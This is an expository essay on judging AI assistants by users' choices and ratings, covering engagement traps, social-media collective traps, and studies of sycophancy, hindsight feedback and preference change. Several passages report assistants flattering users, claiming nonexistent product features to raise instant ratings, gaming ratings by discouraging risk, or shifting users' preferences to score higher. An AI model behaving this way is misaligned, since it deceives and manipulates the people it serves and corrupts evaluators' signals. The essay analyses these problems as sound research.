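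There is a good case for relying on users' choices. Someone who pays $20 a month for an assistant gives up whatever else the money would buy, while praising it requires no such sacrifice. Her choice is about this assistant at this price, and it can reflect things only she knows, such as how much she dislikes asking colleagues for help. Relying on her choice also lets her judge what is good for her, whereas an evaluator who overrides it may judge wrongly or favour the company. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) describe many ways choices can mislead, but say they would pick consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation" if they had to choose.

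### From "she chose it" to "it is better for her"

The inference needs several premises:

1. She chose the assistant over going without it.
2. She understood what each option would be like.
3. She chose the option that she would prefer on reflection.
4. What she would prefer on reflection is better for her.
5. Therefore, she is better off with the assistant than without it.

How much an evaluator must assume to learn from the accountant's choice depends on the hidden objective. If the objective is what she wants at the moment she chooses, her choice is almost enough evidence by itself. If it is her considered wishes, the evaluator must also assume that she understood the options and did not act on impulse. If it is how well her life goes, the evaluator must further assume that her considered preferences are good for her.

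Beshears and colleagues identify five circumstances in which people's choices are likely to differ from their true interests. Their evidence comes mostly from saving and investment.

| Circumstance | Evidence | Possible equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees joined the retirement plan within six months if they had to sign up, and 86% to 96% if enrolment was automatic | A subscription renews because the user never gets round to cancelling |
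| Complexity | For every ten extra funds on offer, participation in retirement plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower | A user sticks with a familiar version instead of comparing ten others |
| Little experience | New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones | The accountant changes career only once |
| Marketing | Some funds that track the same share index charge about ten times as much as others | A user picks the best-known brand |
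| Costs and benefits at different times | A third of employees who thought they saved too little planned to save more within two months, but almost none did | A student plans to do an exercise alone, then asks for the answer |

Automatic enrolment changed what most employees ended up with, so probably few of them chose it in any meaningful sense. Complexity, inexperience and marketing make people less likely to understand their options. In surveys, for example, workers on average rated their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. A worker who puts all her savings into those shares may therefore be misjudging the risk rather than seeking it.

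Timing can make people's plans and actions conflict even when they understand everything. Suppose doing an exercise on Friday would burden a student by 4 and benefit her by 6 the following week, and she gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. On Monday, both the burden and the benefit are in the future, so the exercise is worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1 to her and she plans to do it. On Friday, the burden is immediate, so the exercise is worth ½ × 6 − 4 = −1 and she asks the assistant to do it. Her plan and her action reveal opposite preferences, and we can't tell from the choices alone which preference to respect.

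In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen challenged the inference from what people prefer to what benefits them. He described *commitment*, in which someone chooses an action despite believing that another would be better for them personally. For example, an accountant may stay in her job because her brother depends on her salary, although she thinks she would be happier as a teacher. Because she understands her options and has thought carefully, her choice is good evidence of her considered wishes but poor evidence of what would make her own life go best.

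Sen also argued that consistency is the wrong test. A polite guest may take an apple from a bowl of two but leave the same apple for someone else when it is the last one. She has chosen the apple over nothing and also nothing over the apple, which violates the weak axiom, but she has made no mistake. Someone who always did the opposite of what would serve their aims could still satisfy the axiom.

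### Keeping only the rankings that choices never contradict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to keep choices as the guide when they conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, they describe each situation by the set of options $X$ and an *ancillary condition* $d$. This is a feature that may affect what someone chooses but that the evaluator does not count as part of the options, such as their order, the default or the time of the decision. Let $C(X,d)$ be the options that the person is willing to choose in that situation. Option $x$ ranks above option $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

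$$x\,P^{*}\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \;\text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

Suppose a user of the career adviser would make these choices:

| Options | Preselected option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, no assistant | A | A |
| A, B, no assistant | B | B |
| A, no assistant | None | A |
| B, no assistant | None | B |

Versions A and B both rank above having no assistant, because the user never goes without one. Her choices don't show which of the two she prefers, because she chooses whichever the company preselects.

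Bernheim and Rangel proved that these rankings never form a circle, as they would if A ranked above B, B above C and C above A. If someone picks an option in any situation that counts, the rule also never ranks another option available in that situation above it. Every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

However, the rule can leave a lot undecided. In one of their examples, a shopper who can always take nothing picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavours, so the rule cannot rank strawberry jam against taking nothing. It also can't determine whether changing only how options are presented, such as preselecting B instead of A, makes anyone better off.

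Choices over time can leave even larger gaps. Suppose someone gives every future benefit 95% of the weight of an immediate one, however far away it is. If she could commit herself today, she would choose a benefit of 2 in thirty days over a benefit of 1 now. But she might instead be offered, each day, a slightly smaller benefit that arrives one day sooner. She would accept every offer, and because she can foresee this, she may as well take 1 today. Bernheim and Rangel's rule counts both kinds of situation. By their formula, the later benefit ranks above the immediate one only if it is larger than $1/0.95^{30} \approx 4.7$, and below it only if it is smaller than $1/0.95 \approx 1.05$. If the later benefit is a year away, the upper limit is about 135 million. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with numbers like these, their rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement.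 Changing career is more like retirement, so the rule may not help there either.

They suggest deciding more cases by leaving out situations in which people misunderstood their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of a car because they looked the wrong way, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Someone evaluating an assistant might likewise leave out choices by users who wrongly believed that it had checked its facts. But the reason for leaving out a situation has to be independent of the result. In the table, the company could rank A above B by leaving out the row with B preselected, or B above A by leaving out the row with A preselected.

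The rule also can't correct a mistake that people make in every situation. If users prefer a flattering version no matter how the company presents it, that version ranks first.

### How use can rise while value falls

Companies often have much more data on how long people use a product than on which product they would pick. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform that relies on such data to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because the guests keep eating. The host can't tell from this whether the guests love crisps or hope that someone will take the bowl away.

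*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models someone scrolling through posts or videos as two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. *System 2* thinks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as the person's own. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. With probability $p$, the item is so tempting that system 1 moves straight on to the next one, whatever system 2 wants. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average while system 2 is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time spent on it would be worth $W$ elsewhere.

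On average, the person views $1/(1-q)$ items that system 2 wants, with a net gain of $\bar v - W$ from each. Impulse then adds $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which costs $W$ in lost time. The expected use and value of a visit are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{use}] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{value}] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the value would be negative, the person foresees this through system 2 and stays away. The table shows what happens as items become more tempting, with $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$.

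| Probability $p$ that an item triggers an impulse | Items viewed | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Usage triples while the value falls to zero, and then the person suddenly quits. Until then, the platform's data would look the same if the items were getting better. For example, with no impulses and $q = 0.8$, the person would also view five items, but the visit would be worth 10 instead of 1.

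More tempting items may also be more valuable, so they aren't always worse for people. The model shows that use and value can move in opposite directions, but it includes no data on how often they do. It also assumes that the reflective self is right about what the person wants, which someone who regrets having been too cautious might dispute.

Impulse is only one possible reason people use content that isn't best for them. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the content people use most differs from the content that is best for them, the most-used content must be either more tempting, or longer-lasting but less valuable per item. One of their examples of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough.

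An assistant can waste time in the same way. Suppose version A settles a question in 3 turns and gives the user a benefit of 10, while version B takes 12 turns and gives a benefit of 8. If the time and effort of each of the 9 extra turns reduces the benefit by 0.3, B's net benefit is 8 − 9 × 0.3 = 5.3. That is just over half of A's, even though B gets four times as much use, measured in turns.

A user who has only B may be right to finish the conversation, because 5.3 is better than nothing. Her twelve turns are evidence only that B is better than giving up, because the company did not offer her A. If she had tried both and could choose, she would choose A.

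### Quitting alone and quitting together

People may also use something that leaves them worse off without making any mistake. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Let $u(1,X)$ be the value to someone of using a platform when a share $X$ of other people use it, and $u(0,X)$ the value of not using it. If she chooses to use it, we can infer that

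$$u(1,X) > u(0,X)$$

But to know whether the platform's existence benefits her, we have to compare $u(1,X)$ with $u(0,0)$, the value of not using it when nobody else does either, and no individual user can choose that option.

In 2023, researchers asked American college students who actively used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. A computer would generate the actual offer, and students who had named a higher price would not receive it, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The researchers then asked how much students would need if all other participating students at their university were also asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked whether students would want everyone taking part, including themselves, to deactivate, and how much they would pay or need to be paid for this.

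| Average value of four weeks' access to active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Compared with quitting when others get an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone quitting | −$24 | −$6 |

Students needed payment to quit alone, but on average they would have paid for everyone to quit. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for this. If $u(0,0)$ is zero, the averages imply that using TikTok was worth −$24 and being the only one without it was worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. Using TikTok was therefore sensible, even for students who wished it did not exist.

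The researchers found no such reversal for map apps, which suggests that students were not just expressing dislike of technology companies. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the results, reports that the most common reason for staying on a platform was fear of missing out. Among Instagram users, 76% gave it as their main reason, as did 40% of TikTok users.

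The results may not hold for all users. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Students also thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45% chance of happening. This probably made the platforms look better, since students who thought it more likely gave more negative values.

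Assistants could create a similar trap. A job applicant may use one to write cover letters only because other applicants do, even though all of them would rather everyone wrote their own. Taitler and Ben-Porat's *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* presents a theoretical model in which AI can also leave every user worse off than if it did not exist, by drawing people away from websites where users answer each other's questions, such as Stack Overflow.

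### Payments, subscriptions and retention

Researchers have also asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports that the average amount among US adults rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The paper multiplies these averages by the number of users and estimates that the total benefit rose from $116 billion to $172 billion a year.

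The median valuation in 2026 was $11.40, much lower than the average. The half of people with the lowest valuations therefore account for less than 5% of the total, and the estimate depends heavily on a minority who value chatbots very highly. Some of them may be rich, since a wealthy person may ask for more money to give up the same benefit. The question also covers only the case where one person quits and everyone else keeps using chatbots. If the job applicant would need $100 to stop using an assistant while her competitors kept theirs, that figure includes the harm of falling behind them. The $100 would count as a benefit of AI even if all the applicants would be better off without it.

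A subscription is a weaker sign of value if it renews automatically. Beshears and colleagues suggest *active decisions*, in which people must state a choice, with no default. When one company required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its retirement plan, a larger share joined than under voluntary sign-up, but a smaller share than under automatic enrolment. An AI company could likewise ask subscribers to choose between renewing and cancelling, with neither option preselected, so that renewing would at least be a choice.

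Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, is harder to interpret. The accountant may stop using version A because it helped her decide, and keep using version B because she is still undecided. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checks that could help. The product may be tempting users to stay longer than they want if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, or if many users leave as soon as it suggests a break.

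A better test would let users try both versions on similar tasks and then choose one, with neither preselected. Beshears and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the choices of experienced people, who have had time to learn from their mistakes. Relying on experienced users should work well for an assistant that drafts emails, because they soon find out how people respond. It works less well for career advice. After a year, the accountant will know whether the career adviser is quick and pleasant to use. But she will have made her career decision only once, and may still not know whether the advice was good.

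## What people say about the help they received

A company that learns little from the accountant's choices can ask her whether the career adviser helped. Her answer is a *stated preference*, a preference or evaluation a person reports in words, ratings or answers to hypothetical choices. Her answer can cover things that no choice reveals, such as whether a decision she made only once turned out well. But it depends on when the company asks her and what the company asks.

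### Four kinds of report

| Report | Question for the accountant | What her answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Instant rating | Right after the conversation: how good was this advice? | How the conversation felt, and what she expects from the advice |
| Later judgement | A year later: how good was that advice? | Her view of the advice, given what she knows has happened |
| Hypothetical choice | Which of these two lives would you prefer? | Which outcome she prefers, as described to her |
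| Report of well-being | How satisfied are you with your life? | How her life is going, whatever the cause |

The instant rating comes closest to measuring what the user wants on the day she asks, and the report of well-being comes closest to measuring how well her life goes. A later judgement, or a hypothetical choice between carefully described options, may better reflect what she wants after careful thought.

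All four can suffer from *demand effects*, in which people give the answer they think the researcher wants. A user who has just seen a banner about a "new and improved" version may rate it higher. Researchers usually reply that the pressure cancels out when they compare two groups who both feel it, but this works only if users can't tell which version the company favours.

Memory distorts how people judge experiences that last a while. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, which involved more pain overall but ended less painfully. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little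 weight to its length.

Suppose the accountant rates each of five turns in a conversation. Version A scores 6, 7, 7, 7 and 4, the last for a warning about her pension. Version B scores 4, 5, 5, 5 and 8, the last for a compliment. A has the higher average, 6.2 against 5.4. But if she remembers only the best turn and the last one, the averages are 5.5 for A and 8 for B. The standard remedy is to ask people several times during the experience and average their answers. But a plain average isn't obviously right for advice, because the warning about her pension may be worth more than the four pleasant turns before it.

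*Adaptation* affects reports of well-being. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI companies should offer a mode that aims at users' long-term well-being, and they warn that a short-term gain may not last because people get used to improvements. If the accountant becomes a teacher and her life satisfaction rises to 8, then slips back to 6.5, the gain may really have faded, or she may have raised her standards and now rate as 6.5 a life she would once have called an 8. Researchers can also ask her to rate her old life by her current standards, but then they have to trust her memory of it.

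People also face no consequences for answering hypothetical questions carelessly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and two of the questions got different median answers although they were meant to be roughly equivalent. The median worker also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence and suggests making the question real by taking AI away from some participants for a month.

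### Approval of flattering assistants

Instant ratings are the easiest of these reports to collect, and companies gather huge numbers of them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) examined how flattery affects these ratings. They used one language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to create four assistants. They told the "objective" assistant to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful. They told two others to flatter users, one mildly and one strongly, and gave the fourth no special instructions.

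In one study, 200 people each used one of the assistants to discuss three topics, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people each wrote two emails, got feedback from an assistant and revised them. One email was a complaint about a shop that had sent the wrong headphones. A separate AI model graded the drafts with no information about which assistant had helped. The researchers also ran automated tests of the assistants on factual questions, in which a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

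| Assistant | Correct answers under pressure | Discussions that left people less confident | Average gain in email score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

After the discussions, people rated the objective assistant lower than every other version for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. Extra flattery did not raise ratings significantly above that version's, perhaps because that version was already flattering. On one set of questions, it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, while a neutral assistant would have agreed about half the time.

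The quality of the emails did not justify ranking the objective assistant last. After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, people who used it wrote final emails that scored 0.03 points higher than those of people who used the version without special instructions (95% interval −0.13 to 0.18). A company that chose by user satisfaction would therefore have rejected an assistant that resisted false claims far better and helped with emails about equally well.

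These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the people who reported their satisfaction with the discussions did not write the emails, and the accuracy figures come from yet another task. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the assistants' tone as well as their willingness to agree, so people may have disliked how the objective assistant disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. The email task may also have been too easy to reveal a difference.

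In the discussions, it isn't even clear what would count as a benefit. The four assistants changed people's opinions about equally often. Someone who leaves less sure about the four-day week may have noticed a good counterargument or just grown tired of arguing.

### Liking a companion and feeling better

Well-being is a more natural test for a chatbot that offers company. In *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate analysed 36,027 conversational turns from 52 users of the companion chatbot Replika who had taken part in a 21-day randomised study. The student sorted what the users and the chatbot wrote into 44 categories, then compared these with users' reports of how much they liked the chatbot and how they were doing.

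Liking the chatbot did not correlate with well-being. Users who liked it more tended to praise it and write about it as someone close to them, but they also expressed more distress and spoke more harshly about themselves. A largely different set of signs of distress correlated with worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness.

With 52 people, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.27 to 0.27, so the study can't rule out a modest link in either direction. The study also compares different users, and unhappy people may like a companion chatbot more because they need it more, which could hide a real benefit. As with tumours that disappear before surgery, an association among individuals doesn't show whether making the chatbot more likeable would also make users better off.

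### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about simpler benefits than well-being, such as saved time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list real tasks they wanted to do on software projects they knew well. They then randomly chose, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI tools.

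| Source | Effect of AI on the time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The measured effect also came from the developers' own reports of how long they had spent on each task. They could apparently report this time accurately, but they misjudged how long the task would have taken without AI. If a typical task took 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 minutes with it. A developer who believed that AI had saved 20% of the time must have thought the task would have taken 119/0.8 ≈ 149 minutes without it. Each developer did each task only once, so their experience didn't correct this estimate.

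The trial tested a small group of experts using early-2025 tools, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. In August 2025 the researchers began a second trial with 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

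These figures probably understate the gain. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks for the same reason, and one admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven others away. Some developers worked on something else while AI agents ran, so they found it hard to report how long a task took them.

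One solution is to give everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with the newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. The study compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

Nobody knows the true gains in the second trial, so it is unclear whether developers still overestimate them, but their answers still call for caution. In the survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but a smaller gain in the value of their work. METR suggests one reason is that AI makes it quick to build things, such as an interactive dashboard, that few people would have bothered with before. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have learned from the first trial to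 distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected.

### Written instructions and observed choices

If people misjudge their own experience, perhaps an assistant should learn what they want by watching what they do. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared people's written instructions with their choices. They asked 267 people in the United States to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar pairs, with a cash bonus at stake. Each person later made 13 new choices, and the researchers tested how well an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 could predict them from different information.

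| Information about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as the choices came from the harder pairs. The last row suggests that text can convey nearly everything useful in the choices, and that people's own instructions did worse because such text is hard for people to write. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's. Words such as "highest" and "chance" appeared five times more often in people's instructions than in the AI's, while "expected" and "value" appeared seven times more often in the AI's.

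Choices had the largest advantage for people whose preferences do not follow the standard economic theory of risk. For example, someone may prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the theory predicts the same preference in both pairs. Someone whose preference reverses has to explain how much certainty matters to them, which is harder than writing "play it safe".

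The results also varied between people. Choices predicted better for 46% of them, written instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People could not reliably tell which worked better for them. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them and the agents differed in accuracy, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly more than half.

An agent can predict a person's choices better without tracking their values better. Ellis and Huang scored each agent by its agreement with the person's own later choices, which favours an agent that has learned the person's habits, including bad ones. Suppose a woman writes "always pick the higher average payment" but both times chooses the certain option instead in 3 of 13 pairs. An agent that has seen her earlier choices might predict all 13 later ones, while an agent that follows her rule would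 get 10. The second agent would serve her better if the rule expresses what she wants on reflection, but the first would if she cares about certainty and forgot to write it down. The scores are the same in both cases because behaviour alone can't separate a person's rewards from their mistakes.

The easiest pairs are more informative because one lottery was either better in every respect or worth much more on average, and few people would want the worse one on reflection. Choices predicted 99% of these decisions and written instructions 95%, so the agent that followed people's words probably served them slightly worse here. In the harder pairs, the gap of three or four percentage points could reflect either values or mistakes. Ellis and Huang note that the problem gets worse when people are impatient or want to make a good impression, because their words and choices may differ and it is unclear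 which to trust.

### Choosing between whole lives

Choosing between lotteries is very different from deciding whether to change careers. Researchers can't let people choose a whole life and then live it, but in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of Americans to read life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. Each story described someone's work, family, friendships, income and death in a few paragraphs, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death.

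When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, about 74% made the same choice. The correlation between the two answers, which here is the share who repeated their choice minus the share who switched, was 0.49. If people answer at random with probability $p$ and otherwise follow a stable preference, this correlation equals the chance that they follow their preference both times:

$$(1-p)^2 = 0.49 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.30$$

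Noise of this kind pulls results towards an even split but doesn't reverse them. If 80% of people truly prefer one life, about 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% will choose it. An average over many people can therefore be useful even though one person's answer is an unreliable basis for advice.

The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4. When it reasoned before answering, it agreed with a given person about 68% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 61% of the time. Telling the model about the person's age, family and attitudes did not noticeably help. It seems to have learned what most Americans prefer, which leads to wrong predictions for the roughly one person in five who truly prefers the other life in a typical pair.

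The study compares people with a language model. It doesn't compare what people say with what they decide in real life, so it can't show whether they would be glad of the lives they picked. But as Abdel Haq and colleagues argue, real decisions are not necessarily better evidence. For example, economists have used the extra pay in dangerous jobs to estimate how much people value a longer life, but the people who take those jobs are unusual and most people judge small risks badly.

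For the accountant, a hypothetical choice has an advantage over any rating because she can compare life as a teacher with staying in accounting before doing either. The company would still need to know which life each version of the adviser was likely to lead to.

### Rating advice after acting on it

Another remedy is to wait. An instant rating of advice is partly a forecast, and the assistant can influence the forecast. Let $U(s)$ be the worth of outcome $s$ by the user's hidden objective, $b$ the user's beliefs about the outcome after the conversation, and $P$ the true probabilities. An instant rating reflects the first of these averages, and a rating in hindsight reflects the second:

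$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

Suppose resigning is worth 10 to the accountant if she finds a teaching post near home and −6 if she doesn't, and that her true chance is 50%. Resigning is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average. An assistant that convinces her the chance is 90% raises its instant rating to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4 without changing her prospects. Once she and other users have looked for posts, the average rating falls back to 2.

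Waiting for real consequences is slow and lets bad advice harm people. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates the consequences during training. The assistant advises a simulated customer, who decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer needed. Only after this, a simulated evaluator compares the assistant's performance with an alternative.

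When the researchers also trained assistants on instant feedback, satisfaction in the shopping task rose while the value to customers fell below zero, because the assistant learned to claim features that products did not have. When they trained with simulated hindsight, satisfaction and value rose together. Then 200 real people shopped for imaginary products, with requirements the researchers had set. In the table, value is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

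| Measure | Trained on instant feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Instant rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned products | 64% | 23% |

Ratings in hindsight clearly distinguished the two assistants, which instant ratings could not do. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to deceive, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. But errors in the simulation can still produce bad advice. If nearly every simulated trainee finds a teaching post, training will favour an assistant that recommends resigning. The researchers had a table of every product's features for the shop, but nobody has such a table for careers.

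*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen et al., 2026) proposes collecting later judgements from real users. Its browser extension, BITE, asks people to rate chatbot conversations about topics such as travel, shopping or work. If a later email, such as a hotel booking, is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE asks for a second rating. Users decide each time whether to share what they browsed between the two ratings.

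Eight people used BITE for two weeks. Of their 182 recorded conversations, 71 were rated twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 of these, falling in 32, and accuracy ratings changed in 23, falling in 20. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it.

Only the change in trust was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.045. That is weak evidence because the researchers tested several ratings and the 71 pairs came from just eight people. Most conversations were about homework, where two days may be long enough to discover a mistake. Asking people the same questions repeatedly can also change their answers. One participant became more critical of the chatbot's praise because the surveys kept prompting her to think about it.

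### When the user never learns the alternative

In hindsight, users can learn what happened, but usually not what would have happened otherwise. In the shopping experiment, buyers learned whether their own product met the requirement, and people who bought nothing learned nothing. If an assistant wrongly told a customer that no television in the shop had 8K resolution, she would leave without one and have no reason to lower her rating. A customer who paid $1,000 when another suitable television cost $500 would learn that hers was suitable and might give full marks, although her purchase scored only 0.5 on the researchers' measure of value.

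The researchers can avoid this in a simulation by revealing the features of all the products, but real users rarely get such information. BITE asks for a second rating when a related email arrives. If a chatbot talks someone out of a trip, that person will probably get no booking confirmation, and so no second question. Later judgements are therefore better at exposing advice that led to a bad result than advice that prevented a good one, and an assistant could improve its ratings by discouraging every risk.

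Anderson and colleagues suggest rewarding assistants for reducing users' regret. People feel regret, in the everyday sense, only when they have some idea of what they missed. An accountant who never finds out that she would have loved teaching doesn't regret staying in her job, even if the assistant's regret in the mathematical sense is large because it fell far short of a perfectly informed helper.

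A company can partly avoid the problem by asking users about their lives instead of about the advice. The table gives invented results for two versions of the career adviser, each with its own randomly assigned group of users. The cautious version persuades everyone to stay in their job, and the bold version persuades everyone to become a teacher.

| Report after three years, out of ten | Cautious version | Bold version |
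|---|---|---|
| Rating of the advice | 8 from everyone | 9 from 70% of users, 1 from 30% |
| Average rating of the advice | 8 | 6.6 |
| Life satisfaction | 6 for everyone | 9 for 70% of users, 3 for 30% |
| Average life satisfaction | 6 | 7.2 |

The cautious version gets higher advice ratings because nothing went wrong for its users, but users of the bold version are more satisfied with their lives on average. Users don't have to know how the other career would have gone, because evaluators can learn that from the other group.

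The comparison would miss the difference if the new teachers had raised their standards and now gave the same scores as everyone else. It also commits the company to judging the assistant by life satisfaction. An accountant who keeps her job because her brother depends on her salary would lower the cautious version's average, even if she would make the same decision again.

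## Assistants that change what their users want

An assistant that persuades an accountant to become a teacher may also change what she wants. After three years in a school, she may care more about her pupils and less about money than she did when she asked for advice. So far, we have assumed that each user's hidden objective $\theta$ is fixed. Off-policy evaluation, surrogate outcomes, choices and ratings can show whether one assistant gives users more of what they want than another, but only if users want the same things whichever assistant they use.

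Random assignment does not solve this problem, because it only makes the users of versions A and B alike, on average, in what they want at the start. If B then changes what its users want, the two groups judge their lives by different standards at the end. Old records have a similar weakness, because the old assistant may have shaped the tastes of the people who rated it. Changes that would have happened anyway, such as wanting more free time with age, distort the comparison less because they affect both groups alike.

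### Rewards that an assistant can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build these changes into the mathematics. At each step $t$, the world is in state $s_t$, the person has preferences $\theta_t$, and the assistant takes an action $a_t$. The action affects both the next state and the person's next preferences, with probabilities

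$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any step, including steps at which the person has different preferences, just as a sober person can judge what they would do when drunk. Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so their $\theta$ is broader than the hidden objective.

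An evaluator now has to choose which $\theta$ scores each step. Over $T$ steps, three natural choices are

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t) \qquad U_{\text{current}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t) \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{\theta_T}(s_t, a_t)$$

In one of their examples, an assistant can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and scores a step at −100 if the assistant shows him one and 10 if it does nothing. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores a step at 100 if he is shown a theory and −100 if he isn't. If the assistant stops showing them, he returns to his original views. The table gives the totals over three steps.

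| Standard | Never show theories | Always show theories | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Current preferences | 30 | 100 | Always |
| Final preferences | 30 | 300 | Always |

Under Bob's current preferences, the assistant loses 100 points at the first step by converting him and makes up the loss later, so doing nothing would score higher over only one or two steps. Under his final preferences, converting him is best even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob also judges the step that converted him.

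Common measures roughly match these standards. Clicks and ratings during a conversation reflect current preferences, a survey at the end reflects final ones, and goals that users write down beforehand reflect initial ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time optimize for current preferences. They argue that the usual way of training chatbots, on human comparisons, resembles the final standard because people judge a reply after it may have swayed them.

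The initial standard looks safest in Bob's case, but that depends on where he starts. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the standard favours showing him theories at every step. If he lost interest for some other reason, it would favour winning him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*.

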